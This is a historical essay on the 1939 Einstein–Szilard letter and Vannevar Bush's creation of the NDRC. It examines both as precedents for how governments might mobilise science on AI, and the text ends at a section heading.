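# Vannevar Bush and the 1939 Einstein Letter as Precedents for Government Mobilisation of Science on AI

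## Two wartime precedents and the state of American science in 1939

People arguing about government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly cite two American precedents, the Einstein–Szilard letter and Vannevar Bush's wartime science office. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make a new kind of bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted most of the letter, and Einstein signed it. Bush, an engineer, ran the civilian agency that put American scientists to work on weapons and military medicine during the Second World War. The agency began in June 1940 as the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) a year later.

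Both episodes belong to the early history of the atomic bomb, so people easily confuse them with each other and with the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that eventually built the bomb. Telling them apart requires a little physics and some knowledge of how the American government dealt with science before the war.

### Fission and the chain reaction

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and seemed to find much lighter elements among the products. Most atomic nuclei, which are dense cores of protons and neutrons, turn into nuclei of similar mass when a neutron hits them. Hahn and Strassmann sent the result to Lise Meitner, a physicist colleague who had escaped Nazi persecution and was living in Sweden. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch quickly worked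 out a physical model in which the neutron had split the large uranium nucleus. Frisch confirmed this in Copenhagen with a simple ionization chamber, a detector of charged particles. The Nuclear Museum credits the two papers that followed in the journal *Nature* with being the first to call the process "fission".

A splitting nucleus releases a lot of energy for an atom, but very little on an everyday scale. Fission was of practical interest because the nucleus also releases neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus, producing a chain reaction. How the reaction proceeds depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out; if it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor; and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. With *k* = 2, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and after eighty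 doublings the total number of fissions passes 2 × 10²⁴, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Some neutrons always escape or get absorbed, so each fission has to release appreciably more than one for the reaction to keep going. In March 1939 three teams measured enough neutrons per fission to meet this requirement. Frédéric Joliot-Curie led one in Paris. The other two worked at Columbia University in New York, one under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and one under Szilard.

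A bomb was still a long way from this. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had argued in February that the two main forms (isotopes) of uranium behave differently. The abundant one, uranium-238, splits only when a fast neutron hits it, and generally it just slows neutrons down until it absorbs them. The very rare uranium-235 splits at any neutron speed. Two separate problems followed:

- To get a steady reaction in ordinary uranium, physicists needed a "moderator", a material that would slow the neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi, Szilard and a colleague tried water in April 1939 and found that its hydrogen absorbed too many. Szilard then put his hopes in graphite.
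- An efficient explosive would need uranium-235 in nearly pure form. The two isotopes are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass, and nobody knew how to separate them in quantity.

When Einstein signed the letter, nobody had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, did not estimate until February 1940 that about 5 kilograms of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The American Institute of Physics describes practical use in this period as looking "doubtful or distant to many". Einstein was therefore warning about something that might well not have worked, which matters when the letter is cited as a model of expert warning.

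The discovery of fission caused alarm mostly because Hahn and Strassmann had made it in Hitler's capital. Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939 and announced it with Fermi at a physics conference in Washington ten days later. The discussion there was subdued. Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist who attended, remembered a neighbour whispering "Perhaps we should not discuss this", according to the Nuclear Museum. Germany took over much of Czechoslovakia that March. Several of the most worried physicists, including Szilard and Teller, had fled fascist Europe. The American Institute of Physics even says that fission research got money and institutional backing only because of fear that the Nazis might build an atomic weapon first.

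Szilard began campaigning almost at once to keep the research secret, but talk of secrecy ended when the Paris team published its neutron measurements. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared worldwide by October 1939, and German physicists could read them as easily as anyone else. American journals did not agree to hold back sensitive papers until the spring of 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to vet them. Within a year 237 journals were cooperating. Even so, a paper on element 93, a step toward plutonium, came out in June 1940 and drew an official protest from the British embassy.

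### Federal science before 1940

The physicists who heard Bohr's news were well placed to follow it up. The online history *The Manhattan Project* describes American physicists by the 1930s as an accomplished community that was strongest in experimental work by teams. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, home of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, was the unofficial center of American physics. But the National Academies' *The Evolution and Impact of Federal Government Support for R&D* ranks pre-war American research as a whole behind that of the advanced nations of Europe, where many leading American scientists had trained.

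The federal government paid for little of this research. It spent less than $70 million on research and development in 1940 and financed about a fifth of the national total. Private foundations and the states funded most university research. Most federal money went to government employees who worked on agriculture, defence and natural resources in small government laboratories and experimental stations. The Army and Navy kept the research they supported in their own arsenals. In the First World War, scientists who took on military projects had joined the military to do so.

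Universities rarely asked for federal funds before the war. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, find that the federal government supported hardly any outside research in this period except in agriculture. They attribute this partly to a conflict between scientists' desire for autonomy and taxpayers' need to know how researchers spent public money, which had stalled earlier attempts at large-scale support. Some universities were still wary of bureaucratic control when the war work began.

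The armed services were not pressing for more science either. In 1936 the Army General Staff halved its research and development allocations because it believed that its weapons were adequate and that the money would be better spent on repair and production. Bush made inquiries a few years later and was dismayed to learn that the military had little idea what science could offer in a war and that scientists had no idea what the military needed. Jewett, in *Science in the Defense Program*, recalled that articles on science in future warfare had appeared frequently for fifteen years after 1918 but had mostly aroused interest without leading to concerted action.

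Fermi encountered this indifference in March 1939, five months before the Einstein letter, when he met Admiral Stanford Hooper, technical adviser to the Chief of Naval Operations, to interest the Navy in fission. The meeting produced no agreement, but it alerted Ross Gunn and other scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory. That same month, the laboratory asked a centrifuge expert at the University of Virginia about separating isotopes. Physicists had therefore warned the American government before the Einstein letter, though that letter was the first warning to reach the president.

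Two existing bodies might have organised research for a war. The National Academy of Sciences had a charter to advise the government, but only when a department called on it, and it had to find its own working funds for any research it administered. Jewett, its president, compared it to "a doctor waiting for clients". The other was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress had founded in 1915. It had civilian leadership, access to congressional money and the power to contract with universities and companies, but its field was flight. Bush chaired NACA and modelled the NDRC on it, so Gross and Sampat's statement that the NDRC started with "no precedent to follow" seems slightly too strong. But contracting for research on such a scale, and across so many fields, had no precedent.

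### The people and the dates

Seven men appear repeatedly in what follows.

- Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working at Columbia, had long been interested in neutron chain reactions and drafted most of the letter.
- Albert Einstein, an old friend of Szilard's, lent it his name. He never worked on the bomb; as the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) notes, the authorities refused him a security clearance in 1940 because of his pacifism.
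- Lyman Briggs directed the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, and chaired the Uranium Committee, the advisory group that Roosevelt set up in response to the letter.
- Vannevar Bush had taught electrical engineering, built a machine for solving differential equations and helped to create the Raytheon Company, as Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, relate. He left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 1939 to head the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body.
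- James Conant, president of Harvard, took charge of the NDRC's work on bombs, fuels and gases, and chaired the whole committee from 1941.
- Karl Compton, president of MIT, ran the division for detection and instruments, which included radar. (Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, is a different man and comes into the story of the bomb.)
- Frank Jewett, an engineer, was president of both Bell Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences, and oversaw communications and transport for the NDRC.

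The timeline's official dates for when bodies were established and dissolved come from the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. The two dates for Bush's peacetime plan come from an essay in *A New Endless Frontier* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), an American policy group.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt | American Institute of Physics |
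| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland | American Institute of Physics |
| 11–12 October 1939 | The economist Alexander Sachs brings Roosevelt the letter; Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee | American Institute of Physics; National Archives |
| 12 June 1940 | Bush proposes the NDRC to Roosevelt | Gross and Sampat |
| 27 June 1940 | The NDRC formally comes into being | National Archives |
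| 2 July 1940 | The NDRC renames the Uranium Committee, now one of its own parts | National Archives |
| 28 June 1941 | An executive order creates OSRD, with the NDRC and a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR) inside it | National Archives |
| 9 October 1941 | Bush briefs Roosevelt on British bomb research; Roosevelt authorises preliminary planning for a full-scale effort | American Institute of Physics |
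| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; the United States enters the war within days | American Institute of Physics |
| 31 March 1943 | The Army's Manhattan Engineer District takes over OSRD's atomic contracts | National Archives |
| 17 November 1944 | Roosevelt asks Bush how to carry wartime science into peacetime | SCSP |
| 5 July 1945 | Bush answers with the report *Science, The Endless Frontier* | SCSP |
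| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima | Nuclear Museum |
| 20 January 1947 | The CMR closes | National Archives |
| 31 December 1947 | OSRD ceases to exist | National Archives |

Accounts disagree about when the Army took over the bomb project. SCSP dates it to 1942, and Gross and Sampat date it to mid-1943. The handover happened in stages, and the contracts were transferred in March 1943.

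### A warning and an organisation

The letter is a case of experts warning a government. A few scientists believed they knew something urgent that the president did not, and they looked for a way to tell him. They asked him to secure uranium supplies and support fission research. At first they got an advisory committee, which agreed to spend $6,000 on experiments but did not release the money until early the next year.

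Bush's office is a case of a government organising research. Like the Einstein letter, it began with outsiders lobbying the president, but Bush brought Roosevelt a design for an institution with money, the authority to sign contracts and direct access to the White House. Its remit covered uranium, radar, rockets, explosives and dozens of other problems. Within a year the NDRC had placed more than 200 contracts. Comparing this with the $6,000 for Briggs's committee is a little unfair to him. His committee dealt with one speculative technology while the United States was at peace and France had not yet fallen, whereas Bush made his proposal as the German army closed on Paris.

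The two precedents need different tests. For the letter, the test is whether its warning was correct and how much it changed. The Nuclear Museum's history credits it with leading to the Manhattan Project. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, more cautiously calls Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 the first of many decisions. For Bush's wartime office, OSRD, the test is whether its methods worked and whether they would work on other problems under other conditions. Gross and Sampat complain that people who want a wartime model for modern problems usually name the Manhattan Project and overlook OSRD, which started the American bomb effort's main research contracts and ran much else.

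In June 1940 Briggs's uranium committee, which the Einstein letter had brought about, became a small part of Bush's organisation, the NDRC. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945) records that it had until then been the only committee on uranium with official status. Roosevelt's letter of authorisation to Bush that month placed it under him. The NDRC then remade it as a scientific body without military members. The Army and Navy ordnance officers left, and most of a recently formed scientific subcommittee joined. Briggs stayed on as chairman, and in September Bush promised him $40,000 for chain-reaction research, to start in November.

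People cite the two precedents for different arguments about AI. Researchers who think advanced AI may prove catastrophic are in something like Szilard's position, because they have specialist knowledge of a danger that has not yet materialised and need to persuade a government of it. The 1939 letter gives them an example of a government listening to such a warning. Bush is the more useful precedent for people who already assume that AI matters to the state and want to know what the state should fund, build or direct. In a December 2026 essay, SCSP asks what a version of his 1945 report written for the age of AI would say. It concedes that Bush's plan assumed government would pay, universities would make discoveries and industry would apply them, whereas today industry holds the most advanced tools.

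## The Einstein–Szilard letter: how it was written, delivered and answered

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for almost six years when he asked Einstein for help. In September 1933, as a refugee in London, he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as "moonshine". In his *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled stopping at a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. In 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. So when he applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, he assigned it to the British Admiralty, the only way he knew to keep it secret.

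Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists were relying on a wrong figure for the mass of helium, and his colleagues were not keen to test the others. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. He heard about fission a few weeks later and hurriedly cancelled the withdrawal. Anyone assessing his judgement in 1939 could have pointed to his mistake about beryllium.

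### From Belgium to the White House

By early July 1939 Szilard favoured graphite as the moderator, based on his calculations. According to OSTI, a proper test might need 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, and cost around $35,000. Columbia was reluctant to pay, Fermi was away in Michigan for the summer, and the Army and Navy both refused. Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research but would like to hear about any results.

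Szilard and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, also worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Belgian queen, and on 16 July he and Wigner drove to Peconic on Long Island, where Einstein was spending the summer. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he quickly saw the implications. He was reluctant to write to the queen and offered to write to a Belgian cabinet minister instead. Wigner thought they should not approach a foreign government without telling the State Department, so they agreed to send the department a copy of the letter and give it two weeks to object.

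The original plan was to warn Belgium about its uranium ore and to inform Washington only as a courtesy. It changed because Szilard felt uneasy and consulted Gustav Stolper, a refugee economist, who sent him to Alexander Sachs. Sachs advised the Lehman Corporation, an investment company, and had worked in Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration. He told Szilard that going to a government department was pointless, and offered to deliver the letter himself if Einstein wrote to the president.

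The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) attributes the choice of Einstein to his fame and his personal acquaintance with the Roosevelts. Those were good reasons to have him write to the president, but Szilard first went to him because Einstein knew Queen Elisabeth of Belgium.

Szilard returned to Peconic with Edward Teller on 30 July, according to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter*. Afterwards he prepared a long version and a short one, since he did not know how much a president would read. Einstein signed both and said he preferred the longer one. Both are dated 2 August, but he may have signed them several days later. He returned them by post, and Szilard acknowledged them on 9 August, according to Christie's, which has offered the unsent version for sale.

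The choice of messenger was still not settled. Sachs had suggested that the aviator Charles Lindbergh or the financier Bernard Baruch might do better than he would. Einstein enclosed an introduction to Lindbergh and warned Szilard against trying "to accomplish something too cleverly". Szilard did write to Lindbergh, who later said he had never received the letter. On 15 August Szilard sent the longer version to Sachs and asked him to return it if he could not get it to the president.

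### How much of it Einstein wrote

Lipscombe (2019) states in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* that Einstein did not write the letter, and that Szilard composed it with help from Teller and Wigner and took it to Einstein to sign. In *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson as saying nearly the opposite, that Einstein was "deeply involved in writing it, revising it". DocsTeach, a National Archives site for teachers, calls the letter a collaboration between Einstein, Szilard and Sachs.

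Szilard gave two accounts of how the letter was written. In one, he offered during the second visit to draft it and later sent Einstein the drafts. In the other, quoted by Christie's, Einstein dictated a letter in German to Teller, and Szilard used the German text "as a guide" for his two English versions. In Not Even Past's *The "Einstein Letter"*, the historian Michael Stoff writes that Wigner took dictation on the first visit. He then counts one draft that Szilard composed in his bathtub, another after the second visit and two more after discussions with Sachs. These accounts are compatible if Einstein dictated something on both visits.

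Szilard also wrote a four-page memorandum for the president, *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939), dated 15 August. Its sentence about the poor quality of American uranium ore is almost identical to one in the letter, and both documents describe a bomb that is too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat. These similarities are only limited evidence that Szilard wrote those passages of the letter, because he could have copied them from it. But the technical content must have come from him, because Einstein learned about the chain reaction from Szilard and Wigner in July.

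In March 1945 Einstein told Roosevelt in another letter that he had written in 1939 on the basis of Szilard's judgment "as well as my own". This is weaker evidence of Einstein's own view because Szilard drafted that letter too, as Szilard's biographer William Lanouette told Glenn Elert, who put the texts online in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

The physics and most of the English wording look like Szilard's. Sachs redirected the appeal to the White House. Calling Einstein the letter's main author would overstate his role, but he did more than lend his name. He dictated at least one German text, declined to approach the queen and chose the longer version.

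### What Einstein told Roosevelt and what he asked for

The letter is 45 lines long, and Einstein was much surer of some points than others. The table follows the order of the text in Elert's collection.

| Claim | How firmly Einstein made it |
|---|---|
| Uranium may become an important new source of energy | Recent work "leads me to expect" it |
| A chain reaction is possible in a large mass of uranium | First "probable", then "almost certain" in the immediate future |
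| The reaction would release vast power and create new radium-like elements | No qualification |
| It could lead to extremely powerful bombs of a new type | "Conceivable", but "much less certain" |
| One such bomb, if a boat carried it into a port, could destroy the port and some of the land around it | "Might very well" |
| The bombs could be too heavy to go by air | "Might very well" |
| American ore is poor, Canada and the former Czechoslovakia have some good ore, and the Congo is the most important source | Plain fact |
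| Germany has stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines | "I understand" |
| Germany may have acted early because a senior official's son works at a Berlin institute that is repeating American uranium research | "Might perhaps be understood" |

The letter's claim that a chain reaction was "almost certain" was too strong. The unsent version called it only "likely". Twelve weeks after the letter, Szilard wrote in a paper for Briggs, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), that nobody could forecast success or failure "with any degree of assurance". The physicists still did not know how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons, and a graphite pile would fail if the carbon absorbed too many. Szilard turned out to be right about graphite, but he gave the president a more confident picture than he gave the technical committee.

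Szilard was more careful about the bomb. His August memorandum explains that every experiment so far had used slow neutrons. He thought it would be easy to make "extremely dangerous bombs" if a chain reaction would also run on fast neutrons, but this was still an open question. Neither the memorandum nor the letter mentions uranium-235. Szilard and Einstein were picturing a large mass of uranium, which is presumably why they expected the weapon to need a ship. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of 5 kilograms, six months later, undercut that expectation.

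Einstein had little evidence about Germany. He had heard that it had stopped selling uranium, and he guessed at the reason. He did not claim that Germany had a bomb project.

His requests were modest. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, who might act unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists working on chain reactions. This person would have two jobs:

- to keep government departments informed and recommend action to them, with particular attention to a supply of uranium ore;
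- to speed up the experiments by finding money, "if such funds be required", from private donors, and perhaps by getting help from industrial laboratories.

Szilard later explained that the group wanted only the government's blessing, so that it could raise funds from foundations. Einstein did not ask for a bomb programme, a new agency or federal money.

Einstein asked Roosevelt only to appoint a go-between and look into buying ore, but many retellings overstate the request. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the letter as advice to begin nuclear weapons research immediately, and Lipscombe writes that Einstein urged the United States to start on its own atomic weapons. Einstein reportedly told the chemist Linus Pauling that he had signed a letter recommending "that atom bombs be made". This impression is understandable because the letter describes a terrible weapon and then discusses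 ore supplies, which does hint at building one. The Library of Congress reads the ore passage that way.

### Seventy days

Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, seventy days after the date on it. Sources give three explanations for the delay, all of which may be true. DocsTeach and the FDR Library both attribute it to the outbreak of war, but that can explain only part of it, because Szilard did not pass the letter on until 15 August and Sachs then had it for more than two weeks before Germany invaded Poland. The Library of Congress adds that Sachs feared the president might overlook or misunderstand the letter, so he waited until he could get a meeting. The University of Washington Information School says that White House staff kept the talkative Sachs away.

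OSTI relates that the physicists took Roosevelt's inaction as a sign that he was not taking the nuclear threat seriously, though Sachs had not yet shown him the letter. They had decided to give Sachs two more weeks before looking for another way to reach Roosevelt. Sachs then telephoned to say that he had seen the president.

OSTI says Sachs read his own covering letter aloud at the meeting, while the Library of Congress says he read Einstein's and added comments. According to Christie's, Roosevelt seemed distracted, and Sachs had to come back the next morning. Sachs then began a long story about how Napoleon lost a means of invading England because he had shown no interest in Robert Fulton's steamboat. Roosevelt interrupted to say that Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up". He handed the papers to his secretary, General Edwin Watson, and told him that the matter required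 action, and a committee was in place by that evening.

In the letter, Germany comes last and rests on hearsay. In Roosevelt's summary it was the whole point.

Einstein soon received two replies. On 17 October Watson (1939) thanked him and told him that a board was investigating. Two days later Roosevelt himself wrote, in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), that he had convened the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy to investigate Einstein's suggestion "thoroughly", and that Sachs would work with them. He did not mention money or powers. Einstein had asked for one trusted person who could move between departments, but Roosevelt convened a board of officials under Briggs, which became the Uranium Committee.

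Einstein's name and Sachs's access clearly helped. Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize the year before, had presented much the same physics to the Navy in March without reaching any agreement, and Szilard's own approaches in July had failed. But Europe was still at peace then, and by October any official would probably have paid more attention. Going through Sachs let the physicists bypass the departments that had turned them away, but Roosevelt then handed the question back to officials at much the same level.

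### The first meeting and the $6,000

The committee met on 21 October. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended, along with Colonel Adamson for the Army and Commander Hoover for the Navy. By Szilard's account, money came up by accident. Teller passed on the opinion of the physicist Merle Tuve, who was absent, that the research could not use more than $15,000 at that stage. Adamson then asked how much they needed. Szilard answered that the graphite would cost about $2,000 and that further experiments might bring the total to $6,000.

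Adamson replied that it was naive to think a new explosive would make much difference. It usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, he said, and in the end morale won wars. Wigner, whom Szilard called the politest of the group, remarked that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps the Army's budget should be cut. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

The story makes the Army look foolish, and Szilard told it well, but the size of the grant was not the Army's doing. The Carnegie Endowment, in *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005), calls Roosevelt's response limited and cautious, and the physicists were just as cautious about money. In his October paper for Briggs, Szilard set out a plan in two stages. The first was a small experiment to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. What came next depended on the result:

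- If absorption was large, the full experiment was bound to fail and nobody need start it.
- If it was very small, Szilard expected everyone to favour going ahead at once.
- If it was somewhere in between, they would have to build the pile and risk failure.

The pile would take about 100 metric tons of graphite, in a block roughly 4 metres on each side, with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it. Szilard estimated the graphite at $33,000 or more and 20 tons of oxide at $100,000, together nearly four times the July estimate for the materials. But he hoped that companies would lend most of it, and he wrote that no large spending was necessary until the carbon result was in. He also argued that a failed experiment would be useful, because it would show that nobody could get a chain reaction by simple means in the near future. Without that result, experiments in other countries would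 remain a threat.

He had also backed away from asking the government to acquire uranium ore. In August he had wanted it to get a large stock from Belgium, perhaps as a token reparation payment, and to explain the purchase by citing the ore's radium, which doctors used. By late October he could "hardly" recommend any step that committed government money.

Briggs's committee reported in November and, according to the Library of Congress, recommended acquiring uranium oxide and funding further experiments. At the beginning of February 1940 Szilard was still waiting for word from Washington. He later wrote that nobody in the United States carried out any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. He had also tried private industry, asking the Union Carbon and Carbide Company a few days before the October meeting to lend him the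 graphite, but the company would only sell it. The request to the government had been small enough to grant on the spot, but this also gave officials little reason to hurry.

### The letters of 1940

Einstein tried again in the spring of 1940. Elert's collection lists four letters from him to Roosevelt, but he addressed only the 1939 and 1945 letters to the president. He sent the letter of 7 March 1940 to Sachs, leaving Sachs to decide whether to pass it on, and the letter of 25 April to Briggs.

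In the March letter Einstein reported that German interest in uranium had grown since the war began. Research there was now very secret and had spread to a second Berlin institute, which the government had taken over. He also applied some pressure by saying that Szilard had written a paper describing in detail how to set up a chain reaction, and that it would be published unless someone held it up. He and Szilard had agreed beforehand that Szilard would publish unless the government asked him not to and showed that it was willing to act.

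Sachs forwarded the letter on 15 March. Roosevelt replied on 5 April (the reply is preserved with Szilard's memorandum) that he had asked Watson to arrange another meeting, with Briggs and special representatives of the Army and Navy. He called this "the most practical method of continuing this research", almost the phrase he had used to Einstein in October. When Sachs telephoned Briggs about the meeting, Briggs said that Szilard and Fermi could not come because the matter was secret. Sachs was furious that the men doing the work were excluded. He and Briggs turned out to be talking about two different meetings, and both physicists attended the one on 27 April.

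By then Columbia had received the $6,000 and Fermi had measured the carbon. Sachs told Roosevelt on 11 May that this first experiment had succeeded and that the project was entering a new stage. Germany had just invaded Belgium, so the Congo's uranium was at greater risk.

Einstein's requests had also grown. In his April letter to Briggs, he called for faster work on a larger scale and took up Sachs's suggestion that a board of trustees run a non-profit organisation and raise money for it from the government, private donors or both. He thought this would be much faster than "a loose cooperation of university laboratories and government departments", which fairly describes what his first letter had produced. His March letter had led to another meeting and a request that Szilard hold back his paper, but not to an organisation.

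Sachs asked Roosevelt for an appointment the following week to discuss a new body to direct research from outside the existing departments. A month later the president approved one, but the proposal came from Vannevar Bush, and uranium was only a small part of it.

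## How Vannevar Bush set up a wartime science office

Bush's proposal fitted on one page, but he had spent years in jobs that prepared him to write it. During the First World War he developed antisubmarine devices for the Navy. He and James Conant saw then how poor cooperation between scientists and officers could hamper a war effort, according to the Naval Submarine League. By 1932 he was dean of engineering and a vice president at MIT. At the Carnegie Institution he oversaw a research budget of $1.5 million in fields from astronomy to nutrition, which David Allison (1981), in the NRL history *New Eye for the Navy*, considers good training for what came next. (NRL is the Naval Research Laboratory, which later gave Bush trouble.)

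Bush modelled the new body on NACA, the aviation committee he joined in 1938 and chaired a year later. The heads of the Army and Navy air forces sat on it alongside civilians, so the people who would use the research helped to oversee it. NACA did most of its work in its own laboratories and wind tunnels and placed only a limited number of university contracts. Bush kept the mix of military and civilian members but had the new body rely mainly on contracts.

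### Ten minutes with Roosevelt

After war broke out in Europe, Bush discussed the state of American defence with Karl Compton, his former chief at MIT, with his NACA colleagues, and with Conant and Frank Jewett, who served with him on a committee about scientific aids to learning. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the wartime office's official history, writes that NACA's secretary, John Victory, suggested the name National Defense Research Committee. In May 1940 Victory also drafted a bill to create it.

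An act of Congress would have taken time, and the German army was already crossing France. Oscar Cox, a Treasury lawyer, advised reviving the Council of National Defense, a group of cabinet members set up in 1916 to prepare industry for war. The council had been inactive for years but never abolished, and Cox proposed reviving it just long enough to create the new committee by its own order. Bush took the plan to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, who accepted it and arranged an appointment with the president.

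Bush met Roosevelt on 12 June with a plan in "four short paragraphs in the middle of a sheet of paper". By his own account, he left within ten minutes with the president's "OK-FDR". He supposed Hopkins had already spoken to Roosevelt. The speed is less surprising given how much Victory, Cox and Hopkins had done beforehand.

Roosevelt signed the letters of appointment on 15 June. The Council's order, which he approved on 27 June, brought the NDRC formally into being. It had eight members:

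- Bush, as chairman;
- Conant, Compton and Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology;
- Jewett, as president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Conway Coe, as Commissioner of Patents;
- Brigadier General George Strong for the Army and Rear Admiral Harold Bowen for the Navy.

Bush recruited the civilians by telephone. Conant had two questions, whether the thing was real and whether Bush would head it.

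At the first regular meeting, on 2 July, the members split the work into five divisions. Tolman took armour and ordnance, Coe took patents and inventions, and Conant, Compton and Jewett took the fields described earlier. Bush took none, to keep himself free. The committee also confirmed that it would contract out its research instead of doing it in its own laboratories. It used the Carnegie Institution's headquarters in Washington as its offices. Carnegie Science repeats stories that Bush worked in the long boardroom there and made visitors walk its full length to reach his desk.

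### What the design bought

The most unusual feature was civilian control. Conant had expected that he and his scientific friends would put on uniforms again, as in the last war, but most of them would instead work under contract for a university or company. In a 1968 foreword to Baxter's book, Bush argued that officers in wartime are too busy to think deeply about technical matters, and that temporary staff can take chances that permanent staff cannot. His best example was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set that sits inside a shell and detonates it near its target. The set had to survive being fired from a gun, and Bush admitted that the proposal looked absurd at first.

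The money came from funds the president controlled, so the committee did not have to wait for Congress. At a breakfast in June, Bush suggested that it might spend $5 million in its first year, which some of those present thought was very high. By 8 July he was asking the Bureau of the Budget for $10 million, and he got $6.5 million.

Because the NDRC answered to Roosevelt, no Army or Navy department could redirect its work or hold back its budget. Bush contrasted this with Britain, where much of the money for civilian research passed through military channels. Bureau of the Budget staff reached a similar view in 1944, attributing the success of Bush's office "in large measure" to its independent status (Owens, 1994, *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*).

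Bush made this independence easier for the services to accept by promising to supplement their research and leave their laboratories in place. Victory's draft would have told the committee to "co-ordinate, supervise, and conduct" research on weapons. Gross and Sampat give that wording as the NDRC's actual task, but the June order, as Allison quotes it, told the committee only to "correlate and support" research and to "aid and supplement" the work of the War and Navy Departments. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, welcomed the offer. He expected production problems to overwhelm the Army's own research establishments, and he was willing to transfer some of their projects to the NDRC, along with money.

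Bush also interpreted his powers narrowly. He supported a separate council to screen inventors' ideas, although the first plan had given the NDRC that job, and he turned down research on steelmaking and synthetic rubber. He controlled less work as a result, but other agencies had less reason to fight him.

### The admiral on the committee

Critics called the NDRC an end run by a small group of scientists who had gone around established channels to get money and authority over new weapons. "That, in fact, is exactly what it was," Bush wrote in his memoirs. He argued that going through those channels would have caused delay and that the committee might have lost its independence.

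The most determined opposition came from Admiral Bowen, who sat on the NDRC and also directed the Naval Research Laboratory, where the Navy had developed its radar. Bowen agreed with Bush that the armed forces had neglected research, but he wanted to correct this within the Navy. He cooperated with the NDRC at first. In September 1940, when the head of the Army Signal Corps objected to a visiting British mission sharing secrets with the NDRC, Bowen helped obtain the Navy's consent.

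On 13 December Bowen asked the Secretary of the Navy to turn his laboratory into a Navy Research Center, with the rank of a bureau and the power to supervise all naval research. His main argument was that if the laboratory had received sums like the NDRC's earlier, the NDRC's naval projects would be much further along and some would be finished. The NDRC expected to spend or commit $6.5 million by July 1941, including almost $1 million on a single radar section at MIT. The laboratory's own spending for 1941 would be $865,000, or $2.25 million including projects set up by the Navy's bureaus. Bowen also warned that after the emergency the services would have to either take over the NDRC's unfinished work or keep the NDRC going.

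The complaint about money was fair, but most of the officers who commented on the plan opposed it. Captain R. H. English thought putting the bureaus under the laboratory would be the "tail wagging the dog". H. F. Leary, who directed fleet training, replied that the Navy could not create anything to match the NDRC, whose members' prestige would bring in far more research money than the Navy could. Even Bowen's one partial supporter, the director of naval communications, did not want the laboratory to control all the research funds.

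Bowen therefore lost largely because other naval officers were protecting their own bureaus. Bush's committee had helped its own position by avoiding conflict with Bowen's laboratory. It confined its radar work to microwaves, very short radio waves that the service laboratories were not yet using in their equipment. It also dropped a plan to put its radar laboratory on an Army airfield next to Bowen's, partly because its members doubted that the Navy would accept it there. In July 1941 Jerome Hunsaker, who had just succeeded Bush as chairman of NACA, took over the Navy's dealings with the NDRC, and in August a captain replaced Bowen on the committee.

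Other parts of the services kept their distance for longer. Baxter notes how little the Army's Ordnance Department wanted the NDRC's help with tanks.

### From committee to agency

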